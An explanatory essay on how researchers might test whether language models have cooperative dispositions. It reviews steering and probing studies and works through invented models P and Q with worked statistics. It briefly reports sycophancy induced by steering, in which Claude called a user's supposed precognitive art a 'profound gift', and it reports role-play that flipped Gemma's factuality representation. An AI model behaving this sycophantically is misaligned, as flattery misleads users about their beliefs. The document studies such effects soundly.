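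Human moods also last, so someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similar signal in Claude that would carry a speaker's emotion through every token, even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues of this kind. On new dialogues from the same set, it picked the right emotion out of fifteen in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents its readings were very low, and the passages that activated it most contained little emotion. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

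Anthropic found no persistent emotional state for the Assistant. It adds that when Claude writes a story, the emotion directions represent the character's emotions for a while and may return to representing Claude's at the end.

This does not rule out lasting friendliness in the Assistant. A language model can use its attention mechanism to look back at earlier tokens, so it could retrieve an emotion when needed without keeping it active throughout. The researchers also say they may have missed representations specific to the Assistant. Still, if the model uses the same "loving" direction for whichever character is speaking, its activity during Tolly's lines is weak evidence about anyone other than Tolly, including the Assistant.

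### Affection before the Assistant's replies

Other results from the same study better fit the idea of a friendly Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude twelve user messages, about subjects ranging from a child's first steps to a break-in, and measured the emotion directions at the last token before the Assistant's reply. The "loving" direction was active before every reply.

They then tried eight messages to which the Assistant should respond with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user complained that the last answer had been useless. In all eight, the "loving" direction became much more active between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Emotion readings just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotional content better than readings at the end of the user's message (a correlation of 0.87 versus 0.59).

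If the model's internal activity represents love even when the user is complaining, the model can't simply be matching the user's tone. A stable tendency in the Assistant to respond with care would explain this activity. But a transcript that labels the next speaker "Assistant" also calls for a considerate reply, and the model could be preparing one for that reason.

Activity in the base model gives some support to the second explanation. When a user wrote that they no longer needed their family's opinions because they had the chatbot, the "loving" direction was highly active before the reply in both the base and post-trained models, so post-training cannot be the only source of the affection. More generally, post-training made Claude's emotional profile gloomier, increasing the activity of directions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and reducing that of "playful" and "enthusiastic".

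The "loving" direction is also not the same as concern for a person's welfare. In another test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed ways to test the belief. When the researchers steered it with the "loving" direction, it told the user that they might have extraordinary intuition and called their art a "profound gift". Across tests of this kind, adding the direction made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. A Tolly steered the same way might assure Wren that its battery was fine.

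### What steering did to stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion directions affect what Claude says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every two of them, in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They summarised the choices with Elo scores, a system best known from chess. An activity's score rises when Claude picks it, and rises more when the rejected activity had a high score itself. On the usual chess scale, the chance that Claude picks activity A over activity B is

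P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91 per cent. The scores were 2,465 for being trusted with something important to someone, 1,374 for formatting data into tables, and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people.

The researchers then added an emotion direction to half of the activities and left the others alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. If a steered and an unsteered activity had started with equal scores, Claude would choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well each direction had predicted preferences beforehand.

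These results are good evidence that the directions influence choices and don't just accompany them. But the researchers added each direction only at the tokens that described the activity, which makes an option seem more or less appealing rather than making Claude itself blissful or hostile. Claude also gave up nothing by answering A or B, so the result is little evidence of whether it would help when helping meant giving something up.

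The base model's preferences were mostly similar to the post-trained model's, except that post-training weakened the preference for misaligned and unsafe tasks. This fits the coin-flip experiment, where the preference that post-training added also concerned harm.

### When a direction reverses during a conversation

A probe may also stop measuring what it measured when researchers built it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this for factuality in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied both possible answers. They then trained a classifier to tell the true answers from the false ones by the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ is the classifier's score for an answer, with higher scores meaning more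 factual, then

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)].

A positive margin means that the model represents the true answers as more factual overall than the false ones, and a negative margin means the reverse.

Lampinen and colleagues could make the margin negative just by telling Gemma that it was "opposite day" and adding two examples of reversed answers. This suggested that the classifier was detecting which answer Gemma was supposed to give, not which one was true. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training data, so that it had to use a direction that marked true answers under both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

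This sturdier direction also reversed. The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written them. One was about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about each conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's accuracy changed in a similar way, as the following percentages show.

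| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| The model's identity | 90 | 87 | 63 |
| Consciousness | 86 | 36 | not tested |
| Chakras | 78 | not tested | 0 |

A conversation about consciousness in which Gemma itself took part produced a similar reversal. So a model's activations while reading the robot scene may look much the same whether that model, another model or a person wrote Tolly's lines.

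In another conversation, two copies of a language model argued, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. Another large model had scripted the whole argument, so two separate instances weren't actually debating. After a few turns, the factuality representation flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side, so the same weights represented opposite answers as factual within one conversation. A friendliness direction could flip the same way between a friendly Tolly and a hostile Wren, but Lampinen and colleagues tested only factuality and, on opposite day, ethics.

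Openly fictional stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. Gemma's factuality margin barely changed after it had apparently written a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, and shifted somewhat more after one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious. The researchers asked their questions after each story had ended, so the result concerns how much of a story carries over to the Assistant, not how the model represented the characters during the story. A requested scene about Wren and Tolly may therefore carry over less than a long chat in which the model answers as Tolly.

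Lampinen and colleagues think role-play best explains these changes. On this view, the representations reorganise to suit the part the model is playing, without the model changing its beliefs in any deeper sense. The speed of the changes supports this explanation. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its own answers about chakras, the representation moved substantially, but not completely, back towards the facts.

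The experiments covered only a few conversations and a few concepts. They measured activations after the answer had appeared, so the results don't show that the factuality direction caused the answer. Asking the question may itself have changed the model's role. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

A separate steering test used a direction measured just before the answer. Steering with this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. Its effect on questions about consciousness was the same before and after the conversation. A direction that makes a model more helpful in a short test might therefore make it less helpful after fifty pages of role-play, and only a test at that point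 would reveal this.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, computed as the difference between a model's average activations in responses that show the trait and in responses that don't. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to detect and change traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Researchers usually get the contrasting responses by instructing the model to show the trait or avoid it, so a vector for kindness may capture only how the model plays a kind character.

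In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues described the Assistant axis, which locates the default Assistant among the characters a model can play. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, that work found the Assistant to be a blend of character types learned in pre-training. This finding fits the persona selection theory.

Measuring this axis alongside a friendliness direction could help show where the friendliness comes from. If the friendliness direction were active only when the model was far from the Assistant, the friendliness would more likely belong to a role such as Tolly. If it were equally active near and far from the Assistant, that would be a reason to look for a common source. But the axis compares characters with each other, so it cannot by itself identify an author behind them.

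*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examined what different characters have in common. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict how much the model favoured each task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the model's actual preferences at 0.87. When the Assistant spoke, the probe scored responses to harmless requests 4.52 points higher than responses to harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful responses 1.15 points higher. The scores from a probe trained on a separate text-reading model did not reverse, so the wording of the conversations probably doesn't explain the change.

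The direction seems to represent something like "what the current character favours". Adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other raised the chance that a persona would choose the first task from about 5 to 95 per cent, averaged over six personas. In open-ended conversations, adding the direction made the evil persona more evil.

A direction that works in every role is therefore not necessarily a disposition of the author. It may be a shared mechanism that each character uses for its own ends, so adding it could make a kind Tolly kinder but a cruel one crueller. This sharing has limits. A probe trained on Qwen 3.5 122B's Assistant was almost uninformative about a version of the model fine-tuned to be sadistic, and steering along the direction had no comparable effect in that version. The researchers also looked for a set of preferences underlying all the personas, as the shoggoth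 view might predict, and found no clear sign of one.

### Steering altruism in economic games

Some recent experiments are closer to Tolly's choice because they steer a model while it decides how much to give away. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The model answered 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charity and helping colleagues, under instructions that urged either self-sacrifice or self-interest. Sun and Zhang computed the vector by subtracting the average activations of the self-interested answers from those of the altruistic ones. They then steered the model in economic games by adding the vector, multiplied by a strength β, to its activations.

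In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 of its $100 without steering and up to $55 with steering at β = 3. The steering vector came from answers to dilemmas, so its effect carried over to a different kind of task.

Subtracting the vector worked less well. A small subtraction made the model slightly more selfish, but beyond β = −2 its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may lie along a different direction instead of being the opposite of altruism. At extreme positive or negative values of β, the model became less coherent and occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

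The model's choices also didn't always match its words. In one game, the model had caused its partner to lose $100 and had to decide how much to pay in compensation. As β rose from 0 to 5, another language model's rating of its altruism tripled, but the payment rose by only half. Steering with a similar vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but send less money, often about $30, to a partner who had returned nothing before. It described this as a careful way of rebuilding confidence. Like the model that rated these replies, someone judging Tolly by its lines alone could mistake friendly words for cooperative behavior.

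Sun and Zhang made a separate vector for expecting altruism from others, which overlapped only partly with the one for the model's own altruism. The difference matters in the trust game, where a large transfer may come from altruism or from expecting it of the other player. Other limits are that the study used one small model and one-shot games, and that a single language model both helped select the examples for the vectors and judged their effects.

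In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of prompts that differed in one word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. In the dictator game, the model gave away 49.1 per cent of its money when called generous, 22.1 per cent when called selfish and 46.4 per cent with no persona.

They then broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses them as combinations of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept 2,048 features that consistently distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one, including in eight reworded pairs. To test which features mattered, they ran the generous prompt but gave selected features the values they had under the selfish prompt.

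Changing features associated with multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for features associated with quicker judgements, such as whether a sentence sounds positive. In another comparison, features linked to words about fairness or self-interest changed how much the model gave, but features linked to positive or negative feelings had little effect. Emotional tone and giving therefore seem to depend largely on different features in this model.

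Zhang and colleagues combined the features into a steering vector and applied it without any persona. In the trust game, the model normally sent its partner 16.4 per cent of what it had. Adding the vector raised this share to 43.2 per cent, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The vector had similar effects in other games but hardly changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model write larger numbers.

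Results from the ultimatum game are a reason to doubt that this is altruism. With the vector added, the model offered more as the proposer, but it also required a larger minimum share as the responder. A rejected offer leaves both players with nothing, so a responder who cared only about the proposer's payoff would accept almost any offer. In the dictator game, adding the vector also moved the model's giving closer to an equal split. Both results look more like a preference for even shares than concern for a partner.

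Another problem is that the vector came from the difference between a prompt that asks for a generous character and one that asks for a selfish one. Adding it to the activations may therefore do much the same as writing "You are generous" in the prompt. Doing so shows that the model can be made to give more, but not that it tends to give without intervention.

*Social Priors* (2026) took emotion directions from Qwen3-32B and tested them in decisions about trust. Large interventions could change both the model's beliefs and how much money it transferred, but the effects varied by direction and by part of the model. Strong steering with "disgust" in one group of layers changed some answers by up to 36 percentage points, while steering with it in late layers had little effect. The researchers claim only "limited behavioral sensitivity" to these directions, not a full explanation of why the model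 trusted some partners more than others.

### What an internal test would have to show

To test for cooperation inside a model, researchers should start with examples of helping rather than warmth. They could collect scenes in which one character gives something up for another, and matching scenes in which the character keeps it, then find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two sets. Some helpers should be rude and some of the selfish characters charming, because otherwise the direction may only separate pleasant text from unpleasant text. The researchers should fix the direction before testing it on anything new.

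The direction should stay active across roles and mean the same thing in each. Researchers could measure it while the model writes the Assistant's replies, Tolly's lines, a rival's lines, the narration and the user's half of a chat, using scripts that don't ask for help. If it is active only when Tolly speaks, it is specific to Tolly. If it appears only in the Assistant's own replies, it is evidence about the Assistant. If it favours helping no matter who is speaking, and does so more than in the base model, an authorial preference becomes more likely. A direction that favours whatever each character wants would fail this test, even if it were active in every role. The researchers should also check that the direction still separates helping from keeping near the end of long conversations.

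The direction should also predict help in new settings when helping means giving something up. For example, a direction built from scenes at the depot should predict what the model does when two farms share a well and the choices are called "Circle" and "Square". The measurement has to come before the model decides, and it should predict how many points or dollars the model gives up, not how generous the reply sounds. It should also predict this better than a separate text-reading model that sees only the prompt. If it doesn't, the wording of the prompt may explain the prediction.

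Altering the direction should then change how much the model helps. Adding the direction can show that it can produce help, but only removing it can show that the model's ordinary help depends on it. Removing it means setting the model's value along that direction to a neutral level. Subtracting more pushes the model towards the opposite, which may be a different trait, as Sun and Zhang found. A random direction of the same size should have little effect, and so should the real direction on questions that involve no partner.

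The tests should also vary how much the help is worth to the partner. A direction for concern should increase giving more when each dollar Tolly gives is worth four dollars to Wren than when it is worth only 25 cents. A direction that only favours equal splits or large gifts would not show this difference. The tests also need more than one game, because the direction behind "Cooperate" in Llama-3-8B controlled the choice in the prisoner's dilemma but favoured hunting hare in the stag hunt.

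No published direction seems to have passed all of these tests. A failed search would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because a search for a single direction could miss a cooperative tendency that the model spreads over many features or retrieves from earlier text only when a partner needs help.

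## Two transcripts judged from start to finish

P and Q are invented models, and their results are also invented. A user asks each model for a scene about two old friends, Wren and Tolly. The depot has only four charged battery packs left, and all four belong to Tolly. In P's scene, Tolly hands over two packs and says, "Whatever I have was yours before you asked." In Q's scene, Tolly says more drily, "Take two. You're my friend, and you'd do the same."

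According to the logs, a single model call wrote both robots' parts in each scene, from a prompt that already described them as friends. Neither scene is therefore much evidence about the model's own disposition, and a judge has to rerun the choice under other conditions to learn more.

### Four versions of one choice

In the rerun, each robot has its own instance of the model, and Tolly's instance decides whether to hand over two packs. In every run, sharing makes Tolly miss two deliveries and lets Wren make four more. The prompt introduces the robots either as friends or as rivals for the same contract. It labels the options either "share" and "keep" or "blue" and "yellow", and the colours swap meanings from run to run.

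*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used the same two colours to avoid revealing which game the models were playing. Its prompt also told them that their only goal was to maximise their own points. P and Q get no such instruction, because following it could hide a tendency to help. Both models correctly identify which option leaves Wren with more packs, whatever the labels.

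Each model makes the choice 100 times in each version. The table shows how often Tolly shares.

| Version | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Friends, "share" and "keep" | 92 | 90 |
| Friends, colours | 61 | 86 |
| Rivals, "share" and "keep" | 48 | 78 |
| Rivals, colours | 12 | 71 |

The effect of the relationship is the average gap between friends and rivals when the labels are the same:

P: [(92 − 48) + (61 − 12)] / 2 = 46.5 points

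Q: [(90 − 78) + (86 − 71)] / 2 = 13.5 points.

The effect of the labels is the average gap between words and colours when the relationship is the same:

P: [(92 − 61) + (48 − 12)] / 2 = 33.5 points

Q: [(90 − 86) + (78 − 71)] / 2 = 5.5 points.

P leads by only 2 points in the version closest to the user's original request, while Q leads by 59 points in the version furthest from it. Both models were very likely to produce sharing when asked for friends, so such a request could hardly have revealed a difference between them.

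*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* separates changes to the situation from changes in how researchers present it. Rivalry changes the situation, and a believable Tolly may well share less with a rival. Replacing "share" with "blue" changes only the presentation and leaves the packs the same, so P's drop of 33.5 points means a good part of its sharing depended on the word "share".

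Real models can differ this much. In the same paper, pairs of agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a persona describing a strategic player, written either as prose or as a bullet list. Changing the format shifted cooperation by 76 points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Steadiness alone isn't a sign of kindness, though, because a model that kept all the packs in every version would score zero on both effects. Q's results are interesting because its rate of sharing varies little and is high even at its lowest.

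### Why the warmest scene is a poor guide

P's Tolly has the better line, and someone writing about friendly AI would probably quote it. They would have plenty of similar scenes to choose from, since P shared in 213 of its 400 runs. Readers who saw only the quotation wouldn't know that Tolly kept the packs in the other 187.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how this mistake misled research on ape language in the 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The story became famous, but researchers had not worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. The paper sees the same reliance on anecdotes in research on whether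 AI systems scheme against people. It recommends reporting how often a behaviour occurred, and in what circumstances, alongside any striking example, and this advice applies equally to examples of kindness.

Setting the software to always pick the most probable word would make the comparison worse, even though each version would then have one definitive transcript. Suppose Tolly's choice came down to a single word, with the probabilities that the table suggests. P would then always share with a friend and never with a rival, whatever the labels, so P's results would hide an effect that the labels still have in ordinary use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing randomness in this way because it can change the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. In one of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's randomly generated dilemmas, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in 98 per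 cent of rounds when it always gave its most probable answer, and in 1 per cent when the software sampled its answers normally.

### Giving something up outside the story

Q's Tolly shares even with a rival, but Q itself loses nothing when Tolly shares. The models therefore face another choice, this time as the Assistant. Each has forty tool calls to clean as many customer records as possible, and its score is the number it finishes. In solo runs, both models use every call. In the test, a second agent, which runs on another developer's model, reports that it has run out of calls before finishing its own job. The model can give this agent ten of its calls, which would lower its own score by about a quarter. Nobody mentions friendship or suggests helping.

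In the control, the second agent sends the same message, but the model knows that the agent's deadline has passed and that the software will delete any calls the model releases, so releasing them helps nobody. Keeping the second agent present makes the control stricter. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* explains that the mere presence of a companion can make an animal more likely to act, especially where food is involved. Most prosociality experiments had compared a present partner with an empty compartment. In one experiment that kept the partner present, chimpanzees made the "prosocial" choice just as often when the partner couldn't reach the food as when it could. In another, dogs gave more food to familiar partners when those partners could reach it.

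P releases its calls in 20 of 100 runs, and in 18 of 100 control runs. Q releases them in 64 runs, and also in 18 control runs. Without the control, P would seem to help another agent one time in five. The 18 control runs show that a model may release calls for reasons unrelated to a partner, perhaps because the option is there. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports a result like P's in real animals. The apes chose the option that could also feed a partner in 53 per cent of trials when the partner could get the food, and in 49 per cent when no partner could. The food's position affected their choices much more clearly.

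Chance could produce a gap of 2 points, so the judge needs a standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n separate runs, Miller's method gives

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (n − 1)].

P: √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 99] ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points

Q: √[(0.64 × 0.36 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 99] ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points.

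A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference. P's difference of 2 points has an interval from about −9 to 13, and zero is well within it, so there may be no effect. Q's difference of 46 points has an interval from about 34 to 58, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The labels changed Q's storytelling by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.9 by the same method, so that effect could also be chance. They changed P's by 33.5 points, with a standard error of 4.1, which is too large an effect to plausibly be chance.

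These errors reflect only the variation between runs of one scenario. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set, so repeated answers to one question do not enlarge the sample. Suppose the difference that a partner makes to Q varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 points (another invented figure). With ten scenarios, the standard error of the average would be at least 25 / √10 ≈ 8 points, however many times Q faced each one. The judge would learn very little about how Q behaves in other scenarios by running the customer records scenario a thousand more times.

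Both models should be given the same new scenarios. Almost anyone would help in some of them, and comparing P with Q on each scenario removes much of the variation caused by such differences between scenarios. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this paired comparison to more than two models.

### The verdict on P

P can write generous friends, but how often those characters share depends heavily on the relationship and the wording. When helping lowered its own score, P showed no detectable tendency to help. The judge can rule out an effect as large as Q's in this task, but not a small one. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 3,100 runs in each condition. P's friendly scene is no evidence of a cooperative disposition, and the further tests produced none either.

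P's Tolly shared in only 12 of 100 runs in the last version, but this doesn't show that P is hostile. The prompt there made the robots rivals, and P wrote Tolly as one. Keeping the packs also saved Tolly two deliveries, so a Tolly who was indifferent to Wren would have kept them too. If P were hostile to its partners, we would expect it to release its calls less often when another agent stood to gain than when nobody did, but it released them slightly more often. The interval is still compatible with a mild aversion. The judge could test for one by letting P use up its own calls to destroy the other agent's, with a control in which doing so causes no harm.

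Low scores can also come from the set-up, as Llama-3-8B's did when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. Task design may have had a similar effect in studies of chimpanzees. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, the animals could use the apparatus to feed themselves, but their slight preference for feeding a partner seems to have been a preference for whichever side held more food. The researchers interpreted this as indifference. Yet in *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, chimpanzees paired with their mother or offspring chose the option that fed both animals 79 per cent of the time. When feeding the other meant going without, they preferred to feed themselves. P might likewise help in a different task, particularly one in which helping requires no sacrifice.

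### The verdict on Q

Q's record supports a stronger claim. Its characters shared under every combination of relationship and labels, and Q gave up part of its own score for a partner when no script called for it. This is good evidence of a cooperative disposition in this version of Q, in situations like the two the judge tested. It doesn't show that Q cares about its partners. Q may also have recognised the second agent's message as a test of kindness. The judge could check this by randomly varying how realistic the details are.

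Tolly does not appear in the task with the customer records, so the disposition can't belong only to Tolly. There, the Assistant made the choice in its own turn, which is direct evidence that the Assistant is cooperative. It is still unclear whether Q also favours cooperation as an author, because the Assistant's habits or the conventions of robot stories could also explain why the rivals in the story share.

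Nobody has an internal measure that reliably predicts help that requires a sacrifice in every role, so the best next step is the coin-flip test for helping. In this test, Q and its base model complete texts where a coin decides whether one character helps another. The next word determines whether the character helps, so the judge can read its probability directly instead of sampling answers. Miller points out that this removes random variation between runs, leaving only variation between texts.

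If Q favours helping no more than its base model does, a cooperative Assistant remains the best explanation. If Q favours helping more, the source could be the author or what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", the spread of the Assistant's traits into other text.

To tell these two apart, the judge can repeat both tests on a copy of Q fine-tuned to make its Assistant selfish. The copy should first release its calls much less often than 64 times in 100, which would confirm that the Assistant has changed. If the coin still favours helping as strongly as before, the preference probably belongs to the author. If it no longer favours helping, the Assistant is the likelier source, but this result would be less conclusive because the fine-tuning could have changed the author too.
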